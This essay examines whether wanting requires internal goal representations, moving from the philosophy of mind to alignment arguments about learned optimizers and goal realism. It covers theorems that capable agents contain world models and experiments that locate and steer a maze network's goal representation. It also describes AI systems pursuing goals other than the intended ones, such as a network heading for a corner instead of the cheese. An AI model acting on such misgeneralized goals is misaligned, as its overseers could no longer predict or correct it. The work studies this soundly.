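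Daniel Dennett objected with a story about chess programs, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* (1998) retells. A programmer complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. But nothing in the program meant "I should get my queen out early". The tendency came from many computations, each about something else.

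Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, describes several ways this could happen. In the least interesting one, the program has a rule to bring out whichever piece it currently rates highest. Early in the game that is the queen, so the program builds an explicit goal of deploying the queen as it runs, though nobody wrote that goal into it. Dennett presumably had a different case in mind.

Alternatively, the tendency could come from the order in which the program considers its moves. If it looks at the least valuable pieces first and turns to the queen only when no other move scores well enough, the queen should normally stay back. It will come out early, however, if the scoring favours aggressive moves, because these are rare in an opening and the program will soon run out of acceptable alternatives. The tendency might also depend on the opponents. If the program tries to control the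 centre with poor tactics, good players might exploit this so that only the queen can protect its knights. Cummins remarks that early deployment is then really the opponents' goal.

A chess program could also contain an instruction to move the queen out early in the game. Cummins denies that even this program thinks it should move its queen out early. It carries out the instruction without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled, and it can't use the instruction as a premise in reasoning or revise it in response to evidence. It does represent the positions of the pieces, and it can reason about them.

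These programs differ in a way that matters for wanting, though their openings may not show it. The one with the instruction has a push to move the queen but no representation of an outcome. In the one with the bad tactics, no part pushes for queen moves as such, and the tendency would vanish against different opponents. It is doubtful that any of them wants its queen out in the goal-directed sense. A program that merely has an instruction to move the queen would not clear a path if one of its own pawns shut the queen in. Dennett's example therefore shows that one can usefully describe a program in terms of attitudes that nothing inside it represents, but a program that did clear the path would be harder to explain in the same way.

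The standard reply on Fodor's behalf separates rules from the data they operate on. A computer can't represent every rule it follows, since some have to be built in, so the hypothesis allows the queen rule to be implicit. But Fodor holds that when a belief or desire is an actual episode that helps cause a decision, its content has to be explicitly represented. In a neural network, the weights are the closest thing to built-in rules, and the activations the closest thing to data. On that reading, a mouse whose wanting makes it turn right needs activations that stand for reaching the cheese, but its preference for cheese over other things could be implicit in the weights. Fodor's view therefore supports the claim that wanting requires a representation of the outcome more strongly than the claim that it requires a separate circuit to push for it.

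Fodor cares about this because he thinks explanations that cite wants must be literally true. He wrote that if his wanting doesn't literally cause his reaching, then practically everything he believes is false, as Klempner recounts in *A Defense of Intentional Realism* (1997). Dennett compares beliefs and desires to centres of gravity. An object really has a centre of gravity, in that it moves as though gravity acted at that point, but nobody could cut the object open and take the centre out. Klempner tries to combine the two views, agreeing with Dennett that beliefs and desires are complex dispositions to behave and with Fodor that they cause actions.

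Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, complains that Fodor never shows how the usefulness of such explanations implies that matching internal states exist. But Dennett likes trying the boldest theory first. Biologists learned a great deal by treating genes as distinct pieces of DNA, which helped them find where that picture was too simple. Looking for a cheese circuit could be useful in the same way even if the mouse turned out not to have one. Dennett also raises a possibility that neither side's slogan covers, that there might be internal states that have content and cause behaviour but don't match anything we would ordinarily call a belief or a desire.

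### Robots without goals inside them

In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Rodney Brooks (1991) proposed building robots from parallel "activity producers", each of which connects perception directly to action, with no central system and little communication between the parts. Robots built this way moved around ordinary offices without supervision. *Intelligence without Representation*, a later history with the same title, quotes him as saying that partial models of the world are fine but that he rejects explicit representations of goals, although critics took him to oppose every kind of representation.

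A robot mouse of this sort might have one module that turns it away from walls, another that keeps it moving, and a third that turns it towards the side where the smell of cheese is stronger. It would reach the cheese from many starting points. The difference in smell carries information about the cheese, which the robot uses. The robot also has a push towards cheese, which can conflict with the push away from walls. But nothing in it represents having reached the cheese. Brooks builds in the push, which Fodor can leave implicit, but omits the representation of the goal that Fodor insists on.

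How far a creature can get this way is an empirical question. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, Kirsh (1991) accepts that a surprising amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, because a creature whose senses pick out the right properties can cope with fairly complicated surroundings. But he argues that a creature without concepts eventually reaches a limit. The smelling mouse reaches one at a sheet of wire mesh. Like the early diamond robot at the pane of glass, it stays where the cue is strongest instead of going around. If wanting an outcome includes taking such detours, Brooks's robots do little to show that wanting is possible without something like a world model.

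*Machine wanting* (2013) offers an account of goal-directedness on which the smell itself would matter. It describes a goal-directed system as a small entity inside a larger field, which steers the entity but leaves it enough freedom to stray and come back. The smell around the cheese would be such a field. For human wants, the field would probably lie within the nervous system and contain whatever generates the behaviour. The account therefore also requires something internal in the human case, but it requires a field around the mechanism for action rather than a circuit for each outcome.

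### What theories of desire require

Whether the robot or Aunt Bertha's table wants anything depends partly on what a desire is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire describes several theories that imply different answers.

In its simplest form, the dispositional theory says that to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about, whatever one's internal workings. On this view, a mouse with a mere bias towards "up" and "right" would want to be in the upper right corner. But a person with a stutter is disposed to stutter without wanting to. Many philosophers therefore prefer a more demanding version, on which the agent is disposed to do whatever it *believes* will bring the outcome about. That excludes the biased mouse, which would keep pushing against a wall, but it makes the answer depend on what beliefs are. Wanting requires internal representations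 if beliefs are internal representations, but not if beliefs are also just dispositions, as Dennett holds. Dennett admits that defining beliefs and desires in terms of each other looks circular. He compares it to how chemists specify an element's valence by how it combines with other elements, in a system that as a whole still makes testable predictions.

Even the demanding version has counterexamples. A nervous tennis player's belief that serving a certain way leads to a double fault may cause him to serve that way, even though he doesn't want to lose the point. Some philosophers respond that a desire is a state whose *function* is to bring about the outcome. On this view, wanting requires an internal state with a particular history. A juice-shard would fit well, because reward strengthened its computations for leading to juice.

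Dispositions also vary more than wants do. A tired parent is less inclined to get up and help a child, but doesn't care less about the child's welfare. The bidding formula can express this because it separates a shard's activation from its support for an outcome. This is harder to explain with a theory that equates a desire with its effects on action.

Interpretive theories treat a desire as a state of the whole agent, which the agent has if attributing it makes the best sense of the agent's behaviour as a whole. No particular circuit is necessary, and an interpretationist who looks only at behaviour has to grant that the table wants tea. Some philosophers avoid this by requiring an internal state that plays enough of the usual roles of a desire, such as leading to action, drawing attention to opportunities and causing pleasure when the outcome arrives. The table has no such state, because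 nothing in it plays these roles from one conversation to the next. This requirement is still looser than shard theory's, since the state could be spread over the whole system.

Representational theories such as Fodor's require an explicit representation of the outcome, which must be related to the rest of the mind in a way that makes it a desire rather than a belief or a fear. These theories come closest to the claim that wanting an outcome requires circuits that push for it. The relation has to involve some tendency to act, but that tendency could come from machinery that treats all desires alike, as in Byrnes's model.

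On Timothy Schroeder's reward-based theory, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. Desires typically affect action, but they don't have to, so a creature that could neither move nor feel might still desire sunny days. Wanting an outcome therefore requires representing it, but not being pushed towards it. The theory also implies that a network that has stopped learning has no desires, however many cheese circuits it contains. In the mouse's case, the training algorithm turned reward into learning, so if anything desired cheese, it was presumably the whole training setup. Schroeder bases his theory on the brain's dopamine system, which he takes to be the common cause of the things people associate with desire. Critics reply that, whatever he has found in the brain, the word "desire" doesn't apply to something that never inclines anyone to act.

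In *Lacking, Needing, and Wanting*, Hunter defines wanting something as lacking it while needing it in order to be a good thing of one's kind. This definition doesn't require a mind, so a dry geranium wants water and a rusty gear wants oil. Wants in this sense don't cause actions, although a person who knows about a want can act on that knowledge. If this is what "want" means, the claim that wanting requires such circuits is false. But the claim then no longer concerns what people hope to predict when they ask what an AI system wants.

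### The same argument in AI alignment

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because it runs no search. They thus accept that an agent may contain both a representation of its goal and machinery that uses it, but deny that useful behaviour implies such machinery. Their definition is also narrower than the claim that wanting requires circuits that push for an outcome. Turner's diamond-shard steers the search for plans from within, but might never appear as an objective against which the AI scores its options.

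In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann (2022) expect capable future policies to plan towards internally represented goals. Such a policy represents outcomes, predicts which plans lead to them, and consistently uses these predictions to choose plans that lead to the outcomes it favours. They therefore accept every step of the argument, but as an account of what training is likely to produce. A highly capable network that worked like Brooks's robots would count against their prediction. A lookup table the size of Block's would not, since no training run will ever produce one.

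In *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue against what they call goal realism, the idea that a system's behaviour is driven by a real goal inside it, distinct from the behaviour itself. In their view, talk of goals describes patterns in what a system does, and there is no reason to expect a separate part of the network to hold a goal. They use this against the argument that a trained AI will probably have a bad goal because far more bad goals than good ones would produce good behaviour in training. They object that one can't count the goals a network might hold if no part of it holds a goal.

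Belrose and Pope can accept that a network carries information about outcomes and uses it. They reject the last step, at least if the circuit is supposed to be a single place where the goal is stored. Pope also helped to invent shard theory, which is compatible with this view because it describes many context-dependent influences rather than a single stored goal. The two positions are still in some tension, because shards are supposed to be learned computations that cause behaviour. If researchers can find a shard and predict what happens when they edit it, then talk of what the network favours describes more than its behaviour.

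Soares accepts the premise about behaviour but declines to argue for the rest. In 2023 he proposed saying that an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. An ordinary blender doesn't want to blend apples, but if one spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start to talk about its goals without knowing how it worked. Soares argues that success at long and difficult projects almost amounts to wanting in this sense, because plans keep meeting obstacles, and an agent that changed its target at every setback would rarely reach its original one. The target need not be the one its designers intended. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but they ended up wanting good meals and friends who admire them, and they invented birth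 control.

This account is not about circuits, although Soares finds it hard to imagine such an agent without some fairly strong optimization inside it. It also leaves open which obstacles count. One critic pointed out that a chess program makes excellent plans to win but does nothing if its opponent flips the board over. Soares had already granted that chess programs show a little want-like behaviour, since they reach checkmate however the opponent moves. Whether the program wants to win therefore depends on whether flipping the board counts as an obstacle, and anyone measuring goal-directedness numerically has to make the same kind of choice.

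Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised a different problem. Suppose a system is good at answering "Which action would lead to the most X?" and adapts its answer as obstacles come up. If the system chooses the actions this way, X will keep happening, so the whole setup wants X in the behaviourist sense. But the same system would work just as well if asked about Y. Christiano objected that arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control what an AI wants, whereas here people can change what it wants by changing the question.

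The information bound applies to this system as well. If its answers vary with the target in the question, something inside it must carry information about which target that is. While answering, the system may well represent X, predict which plans lead there and favour those plans over others. It would then have all the circuits that wanting is argued to require, yet a minute later it could use them for the opposite target. Having the circuits is therefore not enough for a lasting want of one's own, whether or not they are necessary. Another participant in the discussion suggested looking instead at the larger system, in which a program repeatedly prompts the model for the next step towards a fixed goal. That system may pursue X for months, but the only lasting record of X could be a line of text in the program, which a search of the model's weights would not find.

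## What theorems prove about the inside of a capable agent

The good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970) is the best-known attempt to prove that a successful agent must have a particular internal structure. A regulator keeps some result steady, as a thermostat does with temperature. The theorem proves that the simplest of the best regulators always respond to the same state of the system in the same way. This is weaker than the claim in the paper's title, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, because even a regulator that responds identically to every state meets that condition.

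A more recent theorem comes much closer to proving the slogan. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its actions change the world. Their proof is a procedure that uses only the agent's choices to work out what it has learned.

### Goals, depth and failure

The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the world moves to state $s'$ with a probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that never changes. The agent has at least two actions, can see the whole state, and can eventually get from any state to any other. A world model here is a set of estimates of these probabilities with bounded error.

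The agent is goal-conditioned, meaning its policy takes a goal as input along with what has happened so far. The maze network from earlier sections is not, since it receives only a picture. A goal-conditioned mouse would take instructions, such as "go to the cheese" or "go to the corner and then to the cheese".

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these, and its depth is the number of steps in the sequence. The agent can also receive an either-or goal, which it achieves by completing any one of several sequences. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. If the robot goes straight to the engineer, that choice provides some information about how likely it is to manage the repair.

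Competence is defined by comparison with the best possible agent. For every goal $\psi$ up to depth $n$, the agent's policy $\pi$ must satisfy

$$P(\psi \mid \pi) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\psi \mid \pi')$$

where $\delta$ is the failure rate. If $\delta$ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal half of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 40% of the time. Such a condition is known as a regret bound. It puts no restrictions on the agent's architecture or training, and it doesn't assume that the agent is rational in any further sense.

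### How a choice gives away a probability

Suppose the mouse's maze contains a sticky flap. Each time the mouse pushes the flap, it opens with probability $p$ and then falls shut again. An observer who has never seen the flap wants to find $p$ by giving the mouse goals and watching its first move. Each goal offers two options:

- turn left, then push the flap $n$ times and have it open at most $k$ times
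- turn right, then push the flap $n$ times and have it open more than $k$ times

The turn at the start only forces the mouse to commit to an option where the observer can see it. The turn doesn't affect the flap, and the mouse can always get back to the flap, so its chance of success with either option depends only on $p$.

The better bet is "more than $k$" when $k$ is small and "at most $k$" when $k$ is close to $n$. An optimal mouse switches from right to left when $k$ reaches the median number of openings, which always differs from $np$ by at most 1. If $n$ is 100 and $p$ is 0.3, it switches at $k = 30$. The observer subtracts a half from the switching point and divides by $n$, which gives an estimate of 0.295 for $p$. Repeating this for every state, action and next state recovers all the transition probabilities.

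These goals are complicated, because there are a great many orders in which a flap can open 30 times in 100 pushes. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, showed that goals with only two sequences are enough. The mouse can turn left and then have the flap open $r$ times in a row, which has probability $p^r$, or turn right and then have it stay shut $m$ times in a row, which has probability $(1-p)^m$. With $p = 0.3$ and $r = 1$, an optimal mouse behaves as follows:

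| Failed pushes required ($m$) | Chance that all of them fail | Chance of one opening | First move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.30 | right |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.30 | right |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.30 | left |

The observer sees only the last column. The switch between three and four failed pushes implies $(1-p)^4 \le p \le (1-p)^3$, so $p$ is between 0.276 and 0.318. If the left-hand option requires two openings in a row, the switch comes between six and seven failed pushes, which raises the lower limit to 0.295. Larger values of $r$ and $m$ narrow the range further.

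The tipping point is less precise for a less competent mouse. With a failure rate of 0.25, the mouse may choose the worse option whenever that option's chance of success is at least three quarters of the better one's, so it could switch at three, four or five failed pushes. If it switches at four, an observer who knows the failure rate can conclude only that $p$ is between about 0.24 and 0.36.

For the original procedure, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate $\hat{P}$ of any transition probability $P$ satisfies

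$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $n$ is now the maximum depth of the goals. For $P = 0.3$, an optimal agent at depth 201 gives an error of at most 0.046. An agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate gives the same guarantee at depth 2,001. So long as the agent doesn't fail completely, deep enough goals will determine the probabilities as precisely as one likes. (When the failure rate is small and the depth large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as $\delta/\sqrt{n} + 1/n$.) Rare events are an exception of sorts. The estimate for an unlikely transition can be wrong by a large factor, so an agent may do well without having learned the odds of things that hardly ever happen.

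Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals up to a depth of 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents that had learned from 500 random steps and 0.034 for those that had learned from 10,000. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, so the procedure seems to work on less competent agents than the proof covers. However, these agents chose their actions by planning with an explicit world model, which was hidden from the procedure. The experiment therefore tests whether a world model can be recovered from behaviour, but not whether agents built without a world model develop one.

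### Which agents the theorem exempts

The theorem does not cover agents that are competent only at goals they must achieve with their next step. Richens and colleagues call these agents myopic and prove that no procedure could recover the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is optimal. A myopic agent only needs to know which action is best. If every action has the same chance of leading to cheese, any choice is optimal, whether that chance is 1% or 99%.

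The theorem also doesn't cover agents with few goals, such as the maze network, because the procedure works by comparing an agent's choices across many goals. Richens and colleagues present the theorem as an answer to Brooks's view that intelligent behaviour doesn't need internal models. It is a good answer for agents that can take on almost any task, but a robot with one fixed job could still work the way Brooks proposed.

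An agent must learn more to cope with new environments than to cope with new goals. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt shows that an agent that adapts to enough changes in its environment must have learned which variables cause which. When two variables change at the same moment, the transition probabilities alone don't determine whether one causes the other.

### Randomness, hidden states and patchy competence

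The original proof assumes that the agent never acts at random. Cifuentes extends it to agents that sometimes do, as long as their failure rate is below one half. An agent with a failure rate of exactly one half could be tossing a coin between the two options every time, so we could learn nothing from its choices.

Cifuentes also drops the assumption that the agent can see the whole state. The result still holds, even in a maze where every square looks the same to the mouse, because the goals have no time limit. A mouse that wanders at random will eventually push the flap as often as required, so only the turn at the start takes any knowledge. The goals also refer to the real state of the maze, so the mouse can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred to what the mouse observes, the result would fail, because a mouse to which everything always looks the same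 could be optimal while knowing nothing about the maze. Cifuentes thinks rewarding speed might break the result too. The extension is therefore weaker support than it sounds for the idea that agents with limited senses must model what they can't see.

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object to a different assumption, that one failure rate holds for all goals. They prove that for any failure rate below 100%, a less than optimal agent that acts without randomness or memory will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. This can happen when small shortfalls multiply. If an agent is 1% less likely than the best possible agent to get a step right, it is only 37% as likely to get that step right 100 times in a row.

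So they certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, using goals whose difficulty depends on that transition alone. If the agent's failure rate on those goals is at most $\delta$, which must be below one half, the error is at most

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P)$$

In one comparison at a depth of 100, this guaranteed an error of at most 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 under the original formula. But the part of the error due to the agent's failures no longer shrinks with depth, so this is an advantage only for agents that rarely fail on the goals in question.

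Lu and colleagues tried this in a maze of 625 squares with an agent that had learned from random exploration. When they put a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent took a nearly optimal route to fetch the key and open the door. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops.

The method can certify a transition only if the examiner already knows its true probability or has a good estimate, so it can't uncover knowledge that the agent has and the examiner lacks. Where an agent does badly, one can always construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour would count as competent. Lu and colleagues therefore make no claim about uncertified transitions, where the fault could be in the agent's model or in its planning.

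### Extracting a model and using one

The theorem holds for any policy that meets the regret bound, including a lookup table like Block's. Suppose a table lists the mouse's best first turn for every goal that involves the flap. An observer could calculate $p$ from the entries, but the mouse would just look up "left" or "right" and never use $p$. Richens and colleagues say their proof shows that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it.

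Even for a neural network, the theorem implies less about the inside than its title suggests. The observer gets $p$ by comparing the mouse's answers to many goals. For each goal, the mouse only has to work out which of two options is more likely, and the proof doesn't require it to ever compute the number 0.3. Richens and colleagues point out that a capable agent's activations must encode a world model, since its policy is a function of them. This is true in the same weak sense as the information bound, and here the information might even be spread across the activations from hundreds of separate runs.

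An intervention could distinguish a network that uses a shared estimate from one that only behaves as if it did. If changing an internal estimate of $p$ from 0.3 to 0.6 makes the mouse turn left even when a single failed push would satisfy the other option, and changes its other choices about the flap to match, then the estimate is driving those choices. Richens and colleagues warn that such tests risk circular reasoning, because assuming that an agent will respond sensibly to every edit more or less assumes that it has a causal model. This is less of a problem for an experiment than for a proof, because in an experiment the agent may well fail to respond sensibly.

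Some theorems do prove things about an agent's internals, by assuming something about them. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) considers an agent that receives information in two batches. For example, the mouse might see a plan of the maze for a moment, and learn what it has to fetch only after the plan is gone. It can keep information from the plan only in its memory. If the possible errands are varied enough, the memory must contain everything in the plan that could matter for any of them. If the mouse also keeps no more than it needs, its memory must be equivalent to a set of probabilities for the possible layouts, given what it saw. The mouse also has to use this memory, because the plan can't affect its later actions in any other way.

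Wentworth's proof requires optimal decisions and the smallest possible memory. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) doesn't require perfection. It shows that if an agent does well on average at a suitable range of tasks that involve predicting the results of actions, its memory must distinguish between situations that call for different predictions.

### What a theorem about wanting would have to assume

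All of these results are about what an agent knows. In the theorem of Richens and colleagues, the observer supplies the goal, and the proof shows how to recover the agent's beliefs about the world from what it does with that goal. The mouse in the example has no preference about whether the flap opens, and tries to get it open or shut depending on the instruction. It is much like the system Christiano described that answers questions about how to get X or Y. The theorem does not establish what, if anything, such an agent would do without instructions.

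The same is true of a newer version of the good regulator theorem, published by Virgo, Biehl and colleagues in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025). They prove that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs that it updates in response to its senses, although these beliefs may be trivial. But the observer also decides which states count as good. For a robot, the good states might come from the designer's specification, and for an animal, from a biologist's hypothesis about its evolution. Virgo and colleagues don't expect the set of good states to be a physical property of the system.

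Richens and colleagues note that planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model, while their procedure derives a world model from a policy and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model. Identifying the goal completely requires knowing how the agent would behave optimally in several different environments, and the method assumes that the behaviour serves some goal. It finds a goal that fits the behaviour, but that doesn't establish anything about the agent's insides.

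Representation theorems, such as Leonard Savage's, have a similar gap. They show that an agent whose preferences are consistent in certain ways behaves *as if* it were maximizing the expected value of some quantity. As Richens and colleagues point out, we may be able to assign beliefs and values even to a policy that picks actions at random.

A proof about the agent's internals could use Wentworth's set-up with the order of events reversed. The mouse would first learn what to fetch, and only then see which of many mazes it was in, so its memory would have to retain the target in the meantime. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) points out that two targets at the same distance in opposite directions are equally valuable to an agent standing between them, yet they require opposite actions. So if the mouse remembered only how good its prospects were, it could not work out which way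 to turn at a fork.

Such a theorem would establish that the agent represents an outcome and uses the representation, which is a good part of the claim about wanting. But it would do so only for targets that someone had given the agent. A mouse that has always sought cheese and always will doesn't need to remember what it is looking for. Because its target never varies, there is no information about the target to measure, and the preference for cheese can be implicit in the weights. Yet people who worry about what an AI system wants are worried about this kind of lasting aim, which nobody has to supply. To cover it, a theorem would probably have to compare agents that had acquired different aims, and assume some limit on size or memory that forces an agent to reuse the same machinery across situations. Showing that the agent contains separate pushes that compete would require yet another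 assumption.

The nearest thing to an attempt is work on the agent structure problem. *Agent structure problem*, by Dovetail, the research group Cifuentes belongs to, describes it as a "pre-formal conjecture" that a system which behaves like an agent probably has the structure of one. Scott Garrabrant wrote about the idea in 2019, and Wentworth later offered a bounty for progress on it. A team spent part of early 2024 trying to make the conjecture precise, but according to *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, the project was too short to find and prove a theorem. According to *Behavior versus structure*, the group cares about structure because agent-like behaviour on some inputs need not carry over to others, whereas agent-like structure implies that it will.

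The word "probably" in the conjecture allows for exceptions such as Block's table, but we can't say what most systems with a certain behaviour are like without some way of weighting the possible systems, for instance by how small they are or how likely training is to produce them. Another version of the conjecture avoids this problem by allowing the structure to be in whatever produced the system. Block's table would then fit the conjecture, because a team of programmers wrote it. But we could no longer use the conjecture to predict what is inside the table.

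## A maze-solving network that represents its goal

None of these theorems shows what training puts inside a network, but researchers can examine trained networks directly. Mini and colleagues did this with the maze network and, to their knowledge, were the first to locate the representation of a goal inside a trained policy network. Jacob Hilton and colleagues had come close in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), which traced how the objects a network detects in the video game *CoinRun* influence its moves. Mini and colleagues also tried to send the mouse somewhere else by editing the network's activations.

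### One network, two destinations

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 maze-solving networks. For the first, the cheese was always in the top-right corner. For the others, it appeared at random within a block of squares in that corner, from 2×2 to 15×15. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the network trained with a 5×5 block, in mazes of up to 25×25 squares.

The network has 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture, so it responds to cheese in much the same way anywhere in the maze. The network receives a picture of the whole maze at each step and has no memory of earlier steps. It trained on 100,000 mazes until it reached the cheese almost every time.

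When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse went to it in some mazes. In others it ignored the cheese and headed for the top right, and occasionally it ended up somewhere else.

This is odder than the case of the mouse that had only ever seen cheese in the corner. Here the cheese could be several squares from the corner, so going to the corner often didn't earn the reward. The network had to learn something about cheese, yet it still tended to head for the upper right.

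### Predicting the choice

The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct path between any two squares. In many mazes, the path to the cheese and the path to the corner run together for a while and then part at a fork, which Mini and colleagues call the decision square. They recorded the mouse in 5,239 mazes that had such a fork and had the cheese outside the 5×5 block. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The mouse was more likely to reach the cheese if:

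- the cheese was close to the top-right corner
- the path from the fork to the cheese was short
- the straight line from the fork to the cheese was short, even if it ran through walls

The last of these, straight-line distance, is the most interesting because an agent that had simply learned to maximize reward should ignore it. Training favours short paths, so such an agent should count steps. Shard theory, by contrast, predicts influences that become active when cheese is near. But the evidence that straight-line distance matters is weak. The two distances from the fork are strongly correlated (0.89), and leaving out the straight-line distance lowers the accuracy only to 81.7%. Across 13 of the networks, a shorter straight-line distance favoured the cheese in nine, made no difference in three and slightly favoured the corner in one. The other two distances had the expected effect in all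 13.

The mouse's choice is predictable, which fits the third part of the claim about wanting, that pushes compete and which one wins depends on the circumstances. The choice would also be predictable if the mouse had a single attraction to cheese that weakened in unfamiliar places, leaving it to drift up and to the right. Behaviour alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

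The 32,768 activations about halfway through the network form 128 channels. Each channel is a 16×16 grid that roughly maps the maze. The researchers looked at these grids while moving the cheese and found 11 channels with positive values at the cheese's location. Channel 55, for example, normally has a value of about 0.6 there.

This shows that the channels carry information about the cheese, but not that the network uses it. To test this, Mini and colleagues ran the network on one maze while replacing the 11 channels' values with those from another maze. If the channels only pass on the cheese's location, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When it is in different places, the mouse should act as if the cheese had moved. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely action at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different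 place, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

If the new location lies down the same branch as the old one, or if the mouse was heading for the corner anyway, the best guess is that nothing changes, so the 40% is not a success rate. The 11% is harder to explain away, because it means the channels also carry information other than the cheese's location.

A second measurement makes this clearer. The researchers averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes, and compared the 11 channels with 11 others chosen at random:

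| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, the cheese's location matters only for the cheese-tracking channels. But swapping those channels has about 70% of its full effect even when the cheese hasn't moved. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this dependence on location is weaker than their hypothesis predicts. They add that an average over all squares can hide large changes at a few decisive ones, which the test at the fork detects. Together, the two results support the first part of the claim, at least for the cheese's location. The network represents where the cheese is and uses this to choose its moves, though the channels also have other functions.

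### Moving the target by hand

In the simplest edit, the researchers set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 and left the picture of the maze unchanged. The mouse often ignored the cheese and went to the part of the maze that corresponded to the edited activation.

This supports the second part of the claim, that the representation pushes action towards the outcome. The edit didn't specify which turns the mouse should take, and the rest of the network computed a route through that maze, so it was treating the edited location as a place to go.

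The redirection is only partial, however. To measure it, Mini and colleagues took the direct path to a target square and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of its steps:

$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps, and $a_i$ is the action that continues along the path from square $s_i$. In 13×13 mazes without cheese, editing channel 55 gave an average per-step probability of 0.647 over all target squares, and a smaller edit to all 11 channels gave 0.695. If each step of a ten-step path has a probability of 0.647, the mouse has a 1.3% chance of walking the whole path without a mistake. At 0.695, the chance is 2.6%. The mouse may still reach the target after a detour, so these percentages understate how often it gets there.

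The edit made the mouse more likely to reach every kind of target, but it worked less well the further the target was from the mouse's usual route to the top right. When the researchers swapped in activations from mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, the mouse usually went to the top right anyway. The mouse often ignores real cheese in such places too, so this isn't necessarily a failure of the method.

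Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits they did not find. The edits may also imitate cheese poorly. A value of +5.5 is about nine times what channel 55 normally shows, and the researchers chose it because it worked well in one maze.

### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

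Mini and colleagues also tried changing the whole layer at once. They ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, with the mouse at the start both times, and called the difference between the two sets of activations the cheese vector. Then they subtracted this vector from the network's activations wherever the mouse went in that maze.

The mouse now mostly ignored the cheese. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the fork fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Most of the lost probability went to the path towards the corner, while turning back and standing still gained very little. Softmax guarantees that when one action loses probability, some other action gains it, but it doesn't determine which one. The corner path gained because something in the network was already supporting it. This is the best evidence from the maze network for the third part of the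 claim, although it doesn't show that the cheese circuits suppress the move towards the corner.

Subtracting the cheese vector seems to hide cheese at a particular position from the network, rather than reduce how much the mouse wants cheese. Subtracting it usually had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position. If the vector measured how much the mouse wants cheese, adding it should have made the mouse pursue cheese more strongly, but it had almost no effect. This fits the first interpretation, because adding the vector would change little if the network already registers cheese at that position.

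To make the top-right vector, the researchers altered a maze so that the mouse could reach the extreme top-right corner, then subtracted the original maze's activations from the altered maze's. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, often in other mazes too, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there.

Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks how much priority to give the corner, and that the vector raises this priority. But the vector may instead make the network respond as if a path to the corner were open, since that was the difference between the two mazes. When the researchers added the top-right vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, they got both effects. The network's attractions to the corner and to the cheese therefore seem at least partly separate.

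### Does channel 55 hold a belief or a desire?

When the team first published these results, a reader asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motivation when it might only encode the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. Turner, who supervised the project, replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" was shorthand for whatever part of the computation attracts the mouse to a spot that normally matches the cheese's location. By that definition, changing where the mouse believes the cheese is also changes its motivation.

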